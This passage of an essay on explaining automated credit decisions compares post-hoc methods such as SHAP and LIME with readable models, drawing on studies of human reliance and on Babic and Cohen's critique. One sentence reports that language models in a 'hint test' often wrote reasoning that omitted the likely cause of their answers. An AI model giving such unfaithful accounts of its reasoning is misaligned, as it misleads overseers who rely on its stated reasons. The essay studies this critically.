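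The treatment of missing features can matter even for a very simple model. Suppose the bank's model uses the agency score but not income. The average risk is 12 per cent and the applicant's is 31, a difference of 19 points. People with incomes like hers average 16 per cent, because they tend to have low scores. A version of SHAP that takes this correlation into account attributes 2 of the 19 points to her income and 17 to her score. A version that varies the features independently attributes all 19 to her score. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise finds that dependence between features can cause disagreement even when the features don't interact in the model.

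The arithmetic in both versions is correct. But if the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have helped, the testers can raise her income and run the model again. The risk stays at 31 per cent, so the second version is right for her question.

Rerunning one model can't remove every conflict. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that features can receive different weights across models that make the same predictions. The bank could therefore replace its model without changing any decisions, yet its letters could give different reasons. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Testers can at least use disagreement to decide where to look, and *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a source of insight into the model.

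### The best case for post-hoc methods

The bank may have an opaque model that it bought years ago and can't rebuild. A post-hoc method can start explaining its decisions immediately if the bank has the model and the inputs, whereas advice that the bank should have chosen a readable model doesn't help people the old one has already refused.

Post-hoc methods can also answer questions that nobody foresaw. Suppose four of the nine unanswered questions in the test were like "Would you have approved me if I had lived here for two years?" The log has no entry for this, but the bank can change the input and run the stored model. If all four answers are correct, the number of questions served rises from 28 to 32, or 80 per cent. The other five questions concern facts that nobody stored, such as what an applicant typed, which the bank can't recover by probing the model.

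Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) defends post-hoc explanations against the objection that most of them simplify the model. It argues that scientific explanations simplify too. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, but it explains the behaviour of gases well except where those details matter. On this view, a post-hoc explanation fails only if it leaves out something that affects which changes would have altered the result.

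This is a good reply, and it means that part of the dispute can be tested. The bank can check whether the change named in a particular letter would have altered that decision. A list of LIME weights is harder to check because it is a vaguer claim about many similar applicants.

The evidence still favours ante-hoc explanations for faithfulness when the model computes its result from the stated reasons, as the additive model does. Not every explanation produced before or with a decision has this advantage. Concept bottlenecks can leak information beyond the named concepts, and language models in the hint test often wrote reasoning that left out the likely cause of their answer. Ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations should therefore go through the same test.

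### Clear models and apartment prices

A correct explanation may still not help its reader. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a clear model, which showed how much each feature added to the price, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, chosen so that the predictions were also the same, with one exception near the end.

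In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had only one bedroom but two and three bathrooms, respectively. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced both far too high.

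People who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the opaque model with eight features, although following it would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people with a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those with an opaque one. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

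The researchers suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared.

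These results suggest that the bank should put a warning such as "the agency matched an old address" above the table of points, where the officer will see it first. They don't show that readable models are a poor choice. The participants were members of the public, and a loan officer might know better what to look for. The experiments also didn't include post-hoc explanations, so they can't show whether those help more than readable models do.

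### Explanations that make people follow bad advice

Later studies have mostly found small benefits. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles. People did better with an AI system that explained itself than with no help. The extra gain over the same kind of advice without explanations was small, based on 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that weight features, give similar examples or show what would change the result.

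*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviews saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. It similarly found that the AI's accuracy made a large difference to the results, while factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

An average can hide people following good advice more and bad advice more at the same time. Suppose loan officers review 100 old applications, and the system's recommendation is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20 (again, the numbers are invented):

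| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 78 |

The officers are equally accurate with and without explanations, but with explanations they catch only two of the system's mistakes instead of six. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, mostly because they followed it more often when it was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

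The bank should therefore count the mistakes its officers catch, as well as ask them whether the explanations are helpful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors alongside trust and confidence. It also shows people the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, so that researchers can tell which one changed a person's mind. The dispatch study relied on ratings and could not show this.

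*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments with financial incentives in which experts who had seen explanations of an AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability. They then handed more tasks to the AI, and did so more effectively.

Whether explanations help may depend on whether people also get feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. It measured how far the combination beat whichever of the two was better alone, in standard deviations. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people got explanations and learned the right answers, the estimate was +0.3, but plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48, so the benefit is uncertain.

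Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none compared people with and without it in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The result is still plausible, because it is hard for people to learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

Lenders will find this difficult to arrange. It can take years to learn whether a customer repays, and a bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. The bank could instead train its officers on applications with known errors, such as a credit report that mixed up two people.

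Explanations for applicants need a separate test. The bank could give former applicants a refusal letter and ask whether they would correct an error, change something before applying again, or request a review. It could then check whether their choice would have worked.

### The charge of insincerity

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP "insincere-by-design", because these methods offer a reason that fits the decision without showing that it was the actual reason.

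They compare LIME to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison. This prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. That reason fits the cases, but the colour of the prisoners' T-shirts might fit them too, and the clerk doesn't know what the judge was thinking.

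Babic and Cohen's other main example is an invented law school that uses a neural network to select students based on their previous grades and admission test scores. A straight line can approximate the network's curved boundary between acceptance and rejection, but only near one point. An applicant with a test score of 175 who relied on such a line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4. If the school instead draws a new line for each applicant, two applicants may compare their explanations and find that these imply contradictory rules.

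Explanations can mislead people about what to change, but giving different people different reasons doesn't by itself make the explanations insincere. The bank's small decision tree might refuse one person because of income and job and another because of a low score, and both reasons would be true. The law school goes wrong when it presents a local approximation as its rule. A clerk who said "I don't know the judge's reason, but here is a pattern from this morning" would be giving weak evidence honestly.

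Sheh and Monteath point out that readers may be unable to tell a post-hoc explanation from one drawn from the decision process. They accept post-hoc explanations for some purposes, such as making a service robot's behaviour less puzzling, but for investigations and legal compliance they want the true reason. The bank could at least state in its letters which kind of explanation it is giving.

People also explain their decisions afterwards, and often get their own reasons wrong. Why should a bank's software meet a standard that a loan officer can't? Babic and Cohen answer that we excuse judges because they can't know all their own motives. Developers don't have that excuse, because they can build a model whose reasons are available. Babic and Cohen don't want to require such models everywhere, because some would be less accurate, but they think a ban on opaque models may be right where democratic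 freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

### Justifying a decision instead

Another defence of post-hoc reasons is that they need not be the actual reasons. Babic and Cohen attribute this view to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a bank may give any legitimate reason consistent with the facts. They rejected it in 2023, using the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the first slows down because of cloud but tells the second that the gap between them had grown too large, the second will wrongly predict what the first does next time, and they may crash. Similarly, a refused applicant who wants to know what to change may change the wrong thing if the bank doesn't give the actual reason.

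Three years later, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) gave justification a much larger role in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. They still think post-hoc methods fail to supply motivating reasons, and still favour simple models where these work. But they argue that motivating reasons are unavailable for models trained on images or large medical records, and that people affected by a decision have a right to a justification rather than an explanation.

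One example is Tom, who is low in a queue for a kidney. He can't judge from a list of feature weights whether his place is fair. To establish that, someone has to argue from considerations such as how urgently each patient needs a kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed, and rule out others, such as race. Understanding how the system works would not be enough either. If Tom learned that a transparent system moved patients down the queue for driving a red sports car, he would have less reason to trust it.

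Babic and colleagues also draw a different lesson from human decision-makers than the 2023 article does. An appeal judge assesses whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what really motivated the trial judge. They suggest that people could likewise apply for a justification of an automated decision when they need one. They think a program should not generate the justification, because they want humans to do the moral reasoning.

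The bank therefore has a duty to defend 20 per cent as a fair limit, which it can't do with its decision log alone. Babic and colleagues name loans among the decisions that need such a defence.

But a sound justification can leave a wrong decision uncorrected. The bank may have good reasons for refusing people with low agency scores, but the applicant's score may be low because of the old address. She needs to know that the score decided her case and where it came from. The pilots' example from 2023 still applies, because she could know that the policy is fair and not know what to change before she applies again.

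The comparison with judges is also weaker for the bank than for Tom's hospital. An appeal court does not examine the trial judge's motives, partly because nobody can recover them. The bank can keep the inputs and the model, run the decision again and check whether a stated reason is correct. For a model as small as its credit scorecard, the bank can give both the actual reason for a decision and a defence of the policy.
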